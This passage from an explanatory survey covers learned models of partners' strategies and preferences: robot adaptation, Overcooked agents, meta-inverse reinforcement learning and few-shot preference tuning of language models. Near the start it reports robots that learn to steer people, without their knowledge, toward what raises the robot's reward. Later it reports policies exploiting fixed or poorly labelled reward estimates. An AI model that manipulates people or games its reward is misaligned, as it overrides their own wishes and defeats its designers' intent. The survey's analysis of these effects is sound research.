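D_KL measures how far the learned distribution of latent vectors departs from a standard bell curve. Even if D_KL were zero, the last term would be 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40, at δ = 0.05. So the guarantee is weak after a study of ordinary size, and it covers only new partners from the same population as the partners in the study.

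LILI and RILI learn to steer people because steering raises the robot's reward, which doesn't account for the person's own preferences. The designers decide whether to encourage steering when they choose the reward and how heavily to weight future rounds. The tower builders had no say because they didn't know the robot was aiming for a particular tower. Training a robot to maximize only the current round's reward, as Xie and colleagues did for comparison, would remove its incentive to steer people from one round to the next.

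### PALM and simulated people who need help

RILI learns about people from the robot's rewards, which can reveal a lot. In the game of tag, the reward was the negative of the distance to the hidden person. A robot that helps someone with limited movement scratch an itch would not automatically receive such a signal. He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, therefore designed PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), which needs rewards only while it trains with simulated people. Its encoder reads the last four steps, including the person's movements, and its decoder predicts the next movement, a. Training minimizes

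‖D(z) − a‖² + c × D_KL(E(z | τ) ‖ N)

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by c, is a penalty like the ToMnet's information bottleneck. N is the standard normal distribution.

In the simpler of two main tasks, a robot arm had to move a simulated person to a target whose direction only the person knew. When the arm made contact, the person pushed at right angles to that direction, with a strength that varied by person. The 36 people used for training had targets in three quarters of the circle, and the 12 used for testing had targets in the remaining quarter. In the other task, the robot had to find and scratch an itch on the person's arm. The itch was in one of three areas for the people used in training and in a fourth area for those used in testing. In the hardest version, people also differed in how heavily they were penalized for moving, so some were more active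 than others.

He and colleagues also trained their system with other prediction targets. One version predicted the robot's next observations and rewards, as LILI does, and another predicted only rewards, as RILI does. In the reaching task, all the methods worked well with familiar people, but predicting the person's actions worked best with unfamiliar ones. Plots suggest this is because action prediction arranged the latent vectors in a ring that matched the circle of target directions, and the vectors for unfamiliar people partly filled the gap in it. The other prediction targets produced no ring. The researchers suspect that rewards are too ambiguous, since a low reward shows that the robot is in the wrong place but not where it should be.

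The table compares PALM with a recurrent network that has no separate latent strategy. The scores are relative to those of an oracle.

| Task | Familiar people: PALM | Familiar people: recurrent network | Unfamiliar people: PALM | Unfamiliar people: recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
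| Itch anywhere, varied activity | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with every group of unfamiliar people, but in the hardest test it earned only a quarter of the oracle's reward. It can also adjust to a new person by retraining briefly on records of their movements, without rewards or labels, and this improved its results with unfamiliar people in the reaching task. No real person took part in these experiments, and He and colleagues name the need to simulate a realistic population as PALM's main limitation.

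### TALENTS and partners who change strategy

Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game, calls for quick adaptation because players can divide the chores in many ways and change roles during a game. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, introduced an agent for it called TALENTS. A later paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), describes the system more fully. Its training has four stages:

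1. The researchers train simulated partners with different habits. For the human study, they used 24 partners, made by rewarding or penalizing chores such as washing plates.
2. They record the partners' games and train a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that represent each record as a distribution over latent vectors. It compresses 50 steps of play into eight numbers and predicts the next 50 actions.
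3. An algorithm groups the latent vectors into clusters. In one kitchen, it found 11.
4. The decoder generates partners from each cluster, and a cooperating agent learns to play with them while receiving the cluster as an input.

With a new partner, the agent has to work out which cluster fits. Running the encoder on the partner's actions would be the obvious method, but its output can be unreliable when people play differently from the training agents. TALENTS instead has each cluster predict the partner's next action. After observing the action, a, it updates each cluster's weight, w_c, in two steps:

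w̃_c ∝ w_c × P(a | c)^η

w_c = (1 − α) × w̃_c + α/K

K is the number of clusters. With η at 1 and α at 0, this would be Bayes' rule. TALENTS sets η to 0.2 and α to 0.4, so it responds less to each action than Bayes' rule would, and then shares 40% of the total weight equally among the clusters. This second step, called fixed share, lets a cluster regain weight quickly if the partner changes strategy.

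Suppose two clusters start with equal weight, and the first gives the observed action a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.4. Bayes' rule would raise the first cluster's weight to 0.67, but TALENTS raises it to 0.52. If the partner kept acting this way, the weight would approach 1 under Bayes' rule but level off at 0.55 under TALENTS. The TALENTS weights are not calibrated probabilities, but they can still show which cluster currently fits best, and the agent uses them only for that.

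Fixed share has a proven bound on regret, the extra loss compared with the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight with a limited number of switches. With a suitable α, regret grows more slowly than the length of the game. But the loss in TALENTS measures errors in predicting the partner's actions, so the bound doesn't directly limit how many points the team loses. If no cluster resembles the partner, even the best one may predict badly.

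The researchers tested the update by replacing a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version without fixed share did not adjust to the new partner and scored lower in the second half. They also compared TALENTS with two other agents, GAMMA and a single best-response agent, on simulated partners it had not trained with. GAMMA also learns from generated partners but does not sort them into clusters, and the best-response agent learns one policy for the whole population. The table gives the average scores after training on the 24 partners with different chores.

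| Kitchen layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The Forced Coordination layout strictly divides the work between the players. The researchers think TALENTS did worse there because many of its generated partners were ineffective, which gave it few rewards to learn from.

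For the human study, the researchers recruited 119 people online. Each person played a four-minute round with each of the three agents on one of three assigned layouts. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent, and people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the single best-response agent. The researchers excluded inactive players and survey responses that failed attention checks, and the reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The study did not test a version of TALENTS without online inference, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from identifying the partner's strategy and how much from better training partners.

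### Named intentions, skill levels and signs of rewards

A latent cluster has no name, so other researchers use outputs with a stated meaning. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an Overcooked agent whose fixed list has 44 intentions. Its training starts by grouping simulated partners according to how well they work with each other's teammates. If J(A, B) is the score when a player from pair A teams up with one from pair B, averaged over both ways of mixing them, the similarity of the pairs is

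s(A, B) = 2 × J(A, B) / (J(A, A) + J(B, B))

Two pairs that each score 200 on their own and average 140 when mixed have a similarity of 0.7. For each group of similar pairs, the researchers train a specialist policy and a network that predicts intentions within that group. They also train a general network that predicts intentions for all partners. During a game, the agent chooses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to those of the general network.

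With simulated partners it had not trained with, this agent matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven layouts when players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. Shortening the list to 11 or 6 intentions changed the average score little, although the detailed list did best. The researchers warn that a coarse list can merge different strategies and lead the agent to choose the wrong specialist. The labels describe what a partner is about to do. Partners are grouped by which ones work well together, so a partner's group doesn't show what it prefers.

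Some systems estimate ability instead. The same paper describes an earlier system, PECAN, that estimates a partner's skill level from previous episodes and adjusts its policy accordingly. Dubey and colleagues (2026) estimate more specific abilities, such as planning depth and memory, but do not use the estimates for cooperation.

*ToMCAT* comes closer to inferring preferences. In its cooking game, each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. Its ToMnet-style module predicts each teammate's next action and whether each of the teammate's weights is positive, negative or zero. A diffusion model, which generates plans by gradually removing noise, then uses the module's embeddings to plan for the whole team. According to the researchers, combining recent observations with these inferences was crucial for adapting to teammates, especially when the agent had no prior information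 about them. But the signs don't show how strong each preference is. An agent that values apples at 10 and pears at 8 has the same signs as one with those values reversed, so a helper that could fetch only one fruit could not use the signs to choose between them.

### What a latent strategy represents

The decoder's target and the agent's reward determine which differences between partners a latent strategy needs to preserve.

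| System | What the encoder reads | What the decoder predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | The robot's previous round | The robot's next states and rewards |
| RILI | The robot's last four rounds | The robot's rewards |
| PALM | The last four steps, including the person's movements | The person's next movement |
| TALENTS | 50 steps of the partner's play | The partner's next 50 actions |

Suppose a cooking partner never washes plates. The partner may dislike washing up, be slow at it, or be used to someone else doing it. The partner acts the same way in all three cases, and the best response is always to wash the plates, so training does not reward the encoder for distinguishing preference from skill or habit. An assistant with other options would need to distinguish them, because a slow partner might welcome a lesson, while one who dislikes the job would rather have a dishwasher.

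The training populations mix these causes too. Some of the partners used to train TALENTS differ in the chores that earn them rewards. Other populations include partners saved partway through training, who are less skilled. In PALM's hardest task, a person's movements depend on where the itch is and how much effort moving takes. A cluster or vector learned from such behavior may reflect any combination of these factors.

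A latent strategy can even describe differences that don't involve preferences. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* includes a signaling game in which one player, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters to her partner, Bob, who has to guess the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, so Bob has to learn which code a new Alice uses, even though every Alice wants him to guess correctly.

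Predicting rewards loses further information, because the model assigns the same latent strategy to two people with different wishes if they affect the robot's reward in the same way. The tower builders present the opposite problem, because their building orders came from the researchers' instructions. A vector that captured those orders perfectly would still contain no information about which tower anyone wanted. This matters little in Overcooked, because both players earn points from the same deliveries and the designers have already defined success for the agent.

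## Learning reward functions from a few demonstrations

An assistant that has to carry out someone's wishes, unlike an Overcooked agent, needs to estimate that person's reward function. Several groups have trained networks to do this from a few demonstrations. These networks learn from many earlier tasks, each with its own reward function, much as a ToMnet learns from many earlier agents.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

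Most of these systems use a model of behavior that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. When actions have predictable effects, it gives a whole trajectory, τ, the probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. In the fruit world, walking straight to the apple earns 6 points, and a path with a two-step detour earns 4. The direct path is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the detour. An agent behaves this way if it maximizes its reward plus the entropy, or randomness, of its behavior, which gives the method its name.

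The algorithm fits the model by adjusting the reward function until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. It compares how often the demonstrator visits each state with how often an agent following the current reward would. If the demonstrator enters the south-east corner more often than predicted, the algorithm raises the reward there. Each comparison requires solving a planning problem.

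A few demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions. Someone who walks to a red apple in the south-east corner may want apples, red things or that corner, and a neural network that takes pixels as input can fit any of these explanations. Experience with other tasks can make some explanations more plausible than others.

### Starting parameters that adapt in a few steps

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store this experience in the starting parameters, θ, of a reward network. Their method, MandRIL, has two loops. For each training task, T, the inner loop adjusts the parameters to fit a few demonstrations:

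φ_T = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, and α is the step size. The outer loop scores the adjusted parameters, φ_T, on other demonstrations of the same task, and searches for the starting point that gives the lowest total loss:

min over θ of Σ_T L_test(φ_T)

To improve the starting point θ, the outer loop has to calculate how changing it would affect the result of the inner loop, including the planning inside that loop. A few steps from θ must lead to a good reward function for a task, but θ itself does not have to be a good reward function for any task.

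For a new task, MandRIL runs only the inner loop. Performance kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when training used only one. A few small steps cannot move the parameters far from θ, so θ acts like the center of a prior. Xu and colleagues explain that this procedure matches Bayesian inference with a bell-curve prior only in simple cases and is a coarse approximation for deep networks. MandRIL returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

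The researchers first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks with pictures from the video game StarCraft. The agent had to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two and prefer dirt to grass. The reward network's only input was an image of the board, 80 by 80 pixels in size. After training on 1,000 tasks, the network received demonstrations of a new task in one layout. The researchers then tested its reward function in another layout with the same objects, where memorizing the demonstrated path would not help.

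With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL's reward functions led to substantially better policies than the alternatives did, even when the objects were new. A separate network trained from scratch matched MandRIL only with 20 or more demonstrations. The researchers also tried networks that took the demonstrations as input and output a reward function without further fitting, which is closer to how a ToMnet works. These networks did well in the demonstrated layout but poorly in the new one, though they had only 1,000 training tasks, compared with the ToMnet's millions of examples.

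The other tests took place in simulated houses, where the reward network received first-person views with every object labeled by type. In each task, the agent had to go to an object or place, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks and received five demonstrations of each new one. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed.

| Method | Carry, familiar houses | Navigate, familiar houses | Carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
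|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary pre-training, then fitting | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before fitting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL's advantage over learning from scratch was 8 to 10 percentage points on carrying tasks but only 1 to 3 on navigation. Ordinary pre-training, which looks for one reward function that suits all the training tasks on average, was worse than no pre-training. The large gap between copying and the other methods is partly because the reward-based methods could plan. They had an exact model of how the agent moves and could compute the best policy for their reward functions, while the copying method had only the five demonstrations.

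### A context variable inferred from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which infers a reward function from only one demonstration, without a model of the environment. An inference network, q(m | τ), uses the demonstration, τ, to estimate a context variable, m, which might represent the position of a target. A reward network, f(s, a, m), then takes m as an input. The training demonstrations come from many tasks and are not labeled by task.

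PEMIRL trains a reward network and a policy together. The reward network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrators', while the policy learns to make its behavior harder to distinguish. This adversarial method approximates the maximum-entropy fit without computing the normalizing constant Z, but it requires a simulator to run the policy during training.

Without another constraint, the reward network could ignore m and learn an average reward function for all tasks. Yu and colleagues prevent this by also maximizing the mutual information between m and the behavior that the reward function produces:

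I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

The mutual information between m and the behavior τ measures how much an observer could learn about m by watching the behavior. If m is equally likely to mean "apple" or "pear" and the reward function ignores it, the behavior is the same either way and the mutual information is 0. If one value always leads to the apple and the other to the pear, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. Since the exact probability of m given the behavior, p(m | τ), is unknown, PEMIRL generates behavior for a given m and measures how well the inference network can recover m from it.

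Another difficulty is that a reward function can depend on the environment in which the network learned it. A reward of one point for each step east explains a walk to the apple. But if someone builds a wall across the path, an agent following that reward might keep pushing against the wall, while one that values the apple itself would walk around it. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning:

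f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γ h(s′, m) − h(s, m)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The function h can represent progress, such as how far east the agent is. If γ is 1, the last two terms then add a point for each step east and subtract one for each step west, so walking back and forth earns nothing. If h accounts for progress, r can represent the goal itself, though the formula does not guarantee this separation.

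### Training a new policy after the dynamics change

Yu and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward function was still useful after the environment changed. In one task, a simulated point had to go around a barrier in a maze to reach a target. In the other, a four-legged "ant" robot had to walk forward or backward, depending on the demonstration. When the environment stayed the same, PEMIRL's policy scored about as well as the best imitation methods, which copy behavior without estimating a reward function.

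The researchers then gave one demonstration and changed the environment without changing the goal. They moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, and they shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs. Copying the demonstration would now fail, so they trained a policy from scratch on the inferred reward function. The table gives scores under the true reward function; higher scores are better.

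| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, reward from a method without m | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, reward from PEMIRL | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's original policy failed in the changed maze, as the imitation policy did, but a new policy trained on PEMIRL's learned reward function reached the target. The new policy closed 84% of the performance gap between imitation and the expert in the maze, and about half of it for the ant. It trained for an extra 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant. The extra training alone does not explain the result, because new policies trained on other methods' reward signals still failed. Training on the true reward function took 4 million steps in the maze and 15 million with the ant,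 so PEMIRL's estimate was nearly as easy to learn from.

In a separate experiment in the changed maze, removing the mutual-information term lowered the full system's score from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than imitation. The method therefore works only if the reward function depends on m.

This is stronger evidence of a usable reward estimate than an accurate forecast would be, because the new policy had to optimize the estimate under conditions that the demonstration did not cover. But PEMIRL had little to infer about what the demonstrator wanted. In the maze, the true reward depended on the distance to the target, with a penalty for moving too fast, and only the target's position varied between tasks. The ant had only two possible directions. In SpriteWorld, every task used the same costs of 8 for an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The demonstrations therefore only had to identify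 a goal, because the rest of the reward function could be learned from the training tasks. None of these experiments tested whether a few demonstrations can reveal that someone values apples at 10 and pears at 8.

### How these systems differ from a ToMnet

| | ToMnet | MandRIL | PEMIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training teaches it to output | Next action, object consumed and future positions | A reward function | A reward function and a policy |
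| Computation for a new case | One run of the network | Up to 20 gradient steps, each with planning | One run to infer m, then reinforcement learning if the dynamics have changed |
| Assumption about the agent it observes | It resembles the training agents | It follows the maximum-entropy model | It follows the maximum-entropy model |

A ToMnet is faster than MandRIL and PEMIRL, and it can learn to predict agents that plan badly if its training population includes them. MandRIL and PEMIRL produce reward functions that another system can optimize, but like other methods that allow only for random errors, they would tend to infer false preferences from a short-sighted agent's mistakes.

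The experiments did not test this weakness because the demonstrators were near-optimal simulated experts. Xu and colleagues computed optimal behavior from the true costs, and Yu and colleagues trained their experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward function. The results therefore do not cover systematic human errors, such as acting on a false belief.

### Learning from known rewards and poor demonstrations

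Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal. Their system, SRI, learns from simulated tasks in which the true reward is known. A transformer summarizes the demonstrations as a vector, and another network combines this vector with any state, s, to estimate its reward. Training minimizes

E[(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s))²]

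where f is the transformer, g is the reward network and R(s) is the true reward. The design resembles a ToMnet with a reward as its output in place of an action.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, SRI's estimate approaches the average reward under the exact posterior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that a system that cannot gather more information does best by maximizing this average. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If someone is equally likely to value apples at 10 points and pears at 0, or the reverse, SRI would give each fruit 5 points. It would give the same answer for someone known to value both at 5, even though asking a question would help only in the first case.

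The researchers tested SRI on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 reward labels each. Some demonstrators moved toward a point that was systematically offset from their goal. Others gestured toward the place where an object should go, without picking it up. The researchers scored each new policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it eliminated. Policies trained on rewards inferred from gestures scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Imitation methods scored zero or less, because copying a gesture does not move the object.

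SRI can correct a systematic error because the training data show what each kind of behavior means. But if every training demonstrator reached for the mirror image of the goal, SRI would send the robot the wrong way for a person who reached straight for the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues state that the type of behavior must stay the same between training and use, though nobody has to describe it in advance. SRI therefore doesn't require choosing a planner, which matters because the same behavior can fit many combinations of planner and reward function.

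SRI also needs reward labels for the states that a new policy might reach. When the labels did not cover those states, SRI sometimes inferred reward functions that a policy could score well on without achieving the goal. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations does not solve this when the demonstrations are poor. The researchers suggest collecting more labels in the states that the policy visits. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score for moving an object fell to 0.02 when demonstrators circled the wrong spot, compared with 0.78 for the full dataset.

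Other recent systems use different feedback. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to estimate rewards from comparisons between trajectories, but the comparisons were synthetic and the estimate only has to rank trajectories correctly. *MAVRL* multiplies the likelihoods of several kinds of feedback, so one kind can help where another is ambiguous.

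### Later comparisons and human demonstrations

In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested PEMIRL on nine simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer. It succeeded 11.0% of the time on average, compared with 81.2% for their own method, MPG. They attribute this to the amount of training PEMIRL needs across many tasks, which had to fit within a fixed budget. The comparison favors MPG, because PEMIRL's training is meant to be reused on many future tasks, while Liu and Zhang measured success on one task at a time.

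MPG learns from a few demonstrations of the new task and many of related ones. Its reward combines an estimate of whether an action looks like expert behavior in this task with a bonus for moving closer to states that experts visit. MPG keeps updating both as the policy practices. DVD trained a similar detector in advance and then left it unchanged. It succeeded only 14.6% of the time, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting the fixed reward. A reward estimate is less useful to an assistant acting alone if it works only while its designers keep correcting it.

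Tests with human data are scarcer. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended PEMIRL to large populations and applied it to taxi records from part of Queens, New York. The researchers used a two-valued context variable to represent drivers' preferences, such as for longer or shorter trips. In simulations with real passenger demand, the resulting policy raised drivers' average profit by about 3%. The researchers did not check the inferred preferences against what any driver wanted.

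*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers reward functions for individual drivers. It applies the maximum-entropy method to 35 recorded trajectories and uses the result to predict 15 others. The test uses real behavior, but it measures how closely the predicted paths match the driver's, and the method does not use a prior learned from other tasks. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (2021) learns such a prior and adapts to a new driving task with about ten expert demonstrations, but its tests measure success and similarity to the expert in a driving environment.

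*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) also uses human demonstrations, in a system called Demo2Reward. An expert demonstrates a robot task a few times, and a model that handles images and text uses the demonstrations to improve its own instructions for scoring the robot. The instructions then stay fixed while the robot learns from the scores. The method worked both in simulation and on real robots. Because the expert was showing the robot how to do a chosen task, the experiments do not test whether the system could work out what an ordinary person wants from behavior that includes mistakes.

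## Language models trained on synthetic users

Inferred preferences can guide a language model's answers as well as a robot's movements. Someone who asks for weekend plans might enjoy a museum or a bar crawl, and a few of their earlier choices could show which to suggest. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to use such choices. The model learns across many simulated users, as a ToMnet learns across many agents, and then adapts to a new person from a handful of comparisons.

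### Preference optimization and its implicit reward

AI companies commonly fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. One way is to estimate a reward, r(x, y), for giving answer y to prompt x, and then adjust the model's answer probabilities, π, to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the model before this stage, and the penalty keeps the new model close to it. The best possible π is

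π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. The first term is the implicit reward, which is high for answers that training made more likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training triples the probability of suggesting the museum and halves that of the bar crawl. The museum's implicit reward then exceeds the bar crawl's by 0.1 × log 6, or 0.18. Because the model's own probabilities define a reward, researchers can train the model directly on choices without a separate reward network.

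FSPO adds the user to this procedure. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Pick a simulated user.
2. Build a prompt, x, from a new question and four or eight of the user's earlier choices.
3. Take the answer the user preferred, y_w, and the one the user rejected, y_l, and compute h = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce (h − 1/(2β))².

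This loss, from a method called IPO, is lowest when the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeds the other's by exactly ½. Since the prompt contains the user's earlier choices, the model can rank the same two answers differently for different people. It adapts to a new user through the choices in the prompt, without changes to its weights.

### Writing a description of the user

In a second version, the model first writes a description of the user based on the choices, then answers the question using both the description and the choices. The researchers trained the model to write these descriptions by rewarding those closer in meaning to the simulated user's true description. They call this method user description rationalization, or RAT.

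The description lets people read what the model inferred about a user, but the inference can be wrong. One simulated user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who loved spontaneous adventures and dark humor. The model described someone who valued nature, human connection and environmental sustainability, and it suggested volunteering in a community garden. Singh and colleagues consider this a good qualitative match, although the description left out her love of travel and added an environmental concern that her profile did not mention.

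Some loss is unavoidable because eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user, and one of the test domains had 1,500. The model has to fill in the rest from its prior, which comes from the training population.

### How the synthetic preferences were made

The researchers found no large public dataset of real preferences that suited their purpose, so they generated 1.378 million examples with language models. The examples cover three domains:

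- **Reviews.** Users want reviews of films, books and shows that are positive or negative, and concise or verbose.
- **ELIX ("Explain Like I'm X").** Users want explanations suited to their education. The easy version has five education levels, and the hard one has 550 users with different areas of expertise.
- **Roleplay.** Users ask everyday questions, such as how to travel cheaply. The 1,500 users vary in age, gender and location.

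For Roleplay, a model first listed different viewpoints on each question, then wrote an answer from each. This method, combined with using several models, lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71, where identical answers score 1. Another model read the user's description and chose between two answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair when its choice depended on the order.

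Short descriptions led to contradictory choices. A user whose description did not mention diet might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description. Later choices had to agree with that preference. This reduced the average entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split if every choice were equally uncertain.

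Singh and colleagues concluded that data must be diverse and self-consistent to transfer to real people. Diversity makes it more likely that a real person resembles some of the simulated ones. Consistency ensures that a user's earlier choices help predict the next one, so the model can't do just as well by ignoring them. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They showed that their methods made the data more diverse and consistent, and that more data improved results with synthetic users. They did not report training a model on less diverse or less consistent data and testing it on people.

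### Results with synthetic users

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and compared its answers with the original model's. GPT-4o read the user's full description and judged which answer suited that user better. The table gives the win rates for Roleplay on users and questions that were not in the training data.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate over the original model |
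|---|---|---|
| Original model shown the choices | A few choices | 63.2% |
| IPO without personalization | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Eight choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | Eight choices | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | Full description | 90.9% |

Preference training without any information about the user won 72.4% of comparisons, so much of FSPO's advantage over the original model may come from generally better answers. FSPO won 65.7% with one example choice and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four to do better than training that ignored the user.

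The last two rows are nearly equal, which the researchers take to mean that the model effectively recovers the true description. But the model in the last row had no preference training, so FSPO could match it with a less accurate description and better writing.

FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons on the easy version of ELIX and 91.8% on the hard one. On Reviews, it won 80.4% for user types in the training data and 73.6% for new combinations of traits, such as concise and negative. The paper's main result for synthetic users, an 87% win rate, is an average across the domains.

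### Fifty real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people online, spread evenly across genders and continents. Each participant chose between pairs of answers on one page, and the model used these choices to personalize its answers to 11 other questions. The participants themselves compared those answers with a baseline's, without a description or an AI judge. They preferred FSPO's answer 68.2% of the time over the original model's and 72.3% of the time over that of a model fine-tuned to imitate answers in the synthetic data. The paper's figure of 70% summarizes these two results.

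The 87% and 70% figures therefore differ in their domains and baselines as well as their judges. The 82.6% and 68.2% figures are more comparable, since both come from Roleplay questions and the original model. These tests still differed, because the researchers matched the answers' length, format and number of viewpoints for the human study, since people may favor an answer for any of these.

Part of the remaining gap may come from close calls. The synthetic test excluded comparisons in which GPT-4o's choice changed when the order was reversed, whereas human participants had to choose every time. If they had no preference in 44% of comparisons and picked at random, a true win rate of 82.6% would appear as 68.2%. Real people also have tastes that no written profile lists, while GPT-4o judged synthetic users by the same kind of profile that had produced their choices. And since GPT-4o helped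 to write the questions and profiles, its assumptions about people could affect both the training data and the test.

The human study had no baseline trained on preferences without personalization. It shows that people liked FSPO's answers, but not how much their own choices contributed to this. Giving some participants answers written for somebody else would have tested this directly, as swapping character embeddings did for the ToMnet.

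### Tests on real preferences

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers. They used the implicit reward to predict which of two answers a person preferred. FSPO was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for IPO without personalization. This is evidence that the method works on real people's choices, but not that training on synthetic users transfers to real ones, because the model seems to have been trained on PRISM itself. FSPO's accuracy is high compared with other results on PRISM. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model, although the two papers may have selected their test comparisons differently.

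A larger study suggests that personalization adds less to people's satisfaction. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a profile of the participant in its prompt. The third had trained on everyone's pooled choices, and the fourth had also learned a vector for each participant from that person's ratings.

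| Model | Share of first choices after one answer |
|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% |
| Pooled training | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% |

Participants favored the personalized model over the ordinary one 59% of the time, but over the model with pooled training only 53% of the time, counting only cases where one of the two being compared was their favorite. After full conversations, they rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. The study was not a replication of FSPO, because it used a learned vector for each person, whereas FSPO takes a user's choices from the prompt. But it included the comparison with pooled training that FSPO's human study lacked, and most of the benefit came from preference training in general.

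Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall, but they picked the individual participant's favorite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o read the participant's conversations, it was right 40.1% of the time. Synthetic users may therefore be good enough for comparing training methods but poor substitutes for particular people. Adding detail to their profiles may not help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas based on real participants' demographics and personalities produced preferences remarkably similar to those of personas with no features.

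AI judges can also overrate personalization. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three human raters compared personalized answers with generic ones. The raters judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better, while every AI judge gave higher ratings on average. However, the raters were judging on behalf of other users, who might have disagreed with them.

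### Rival few-shot reward models

FSPO's reward exists only in the model's answer probabilities. Other systems estimate one explicitly. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent person i's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards:

r_i(x, y) = λ₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

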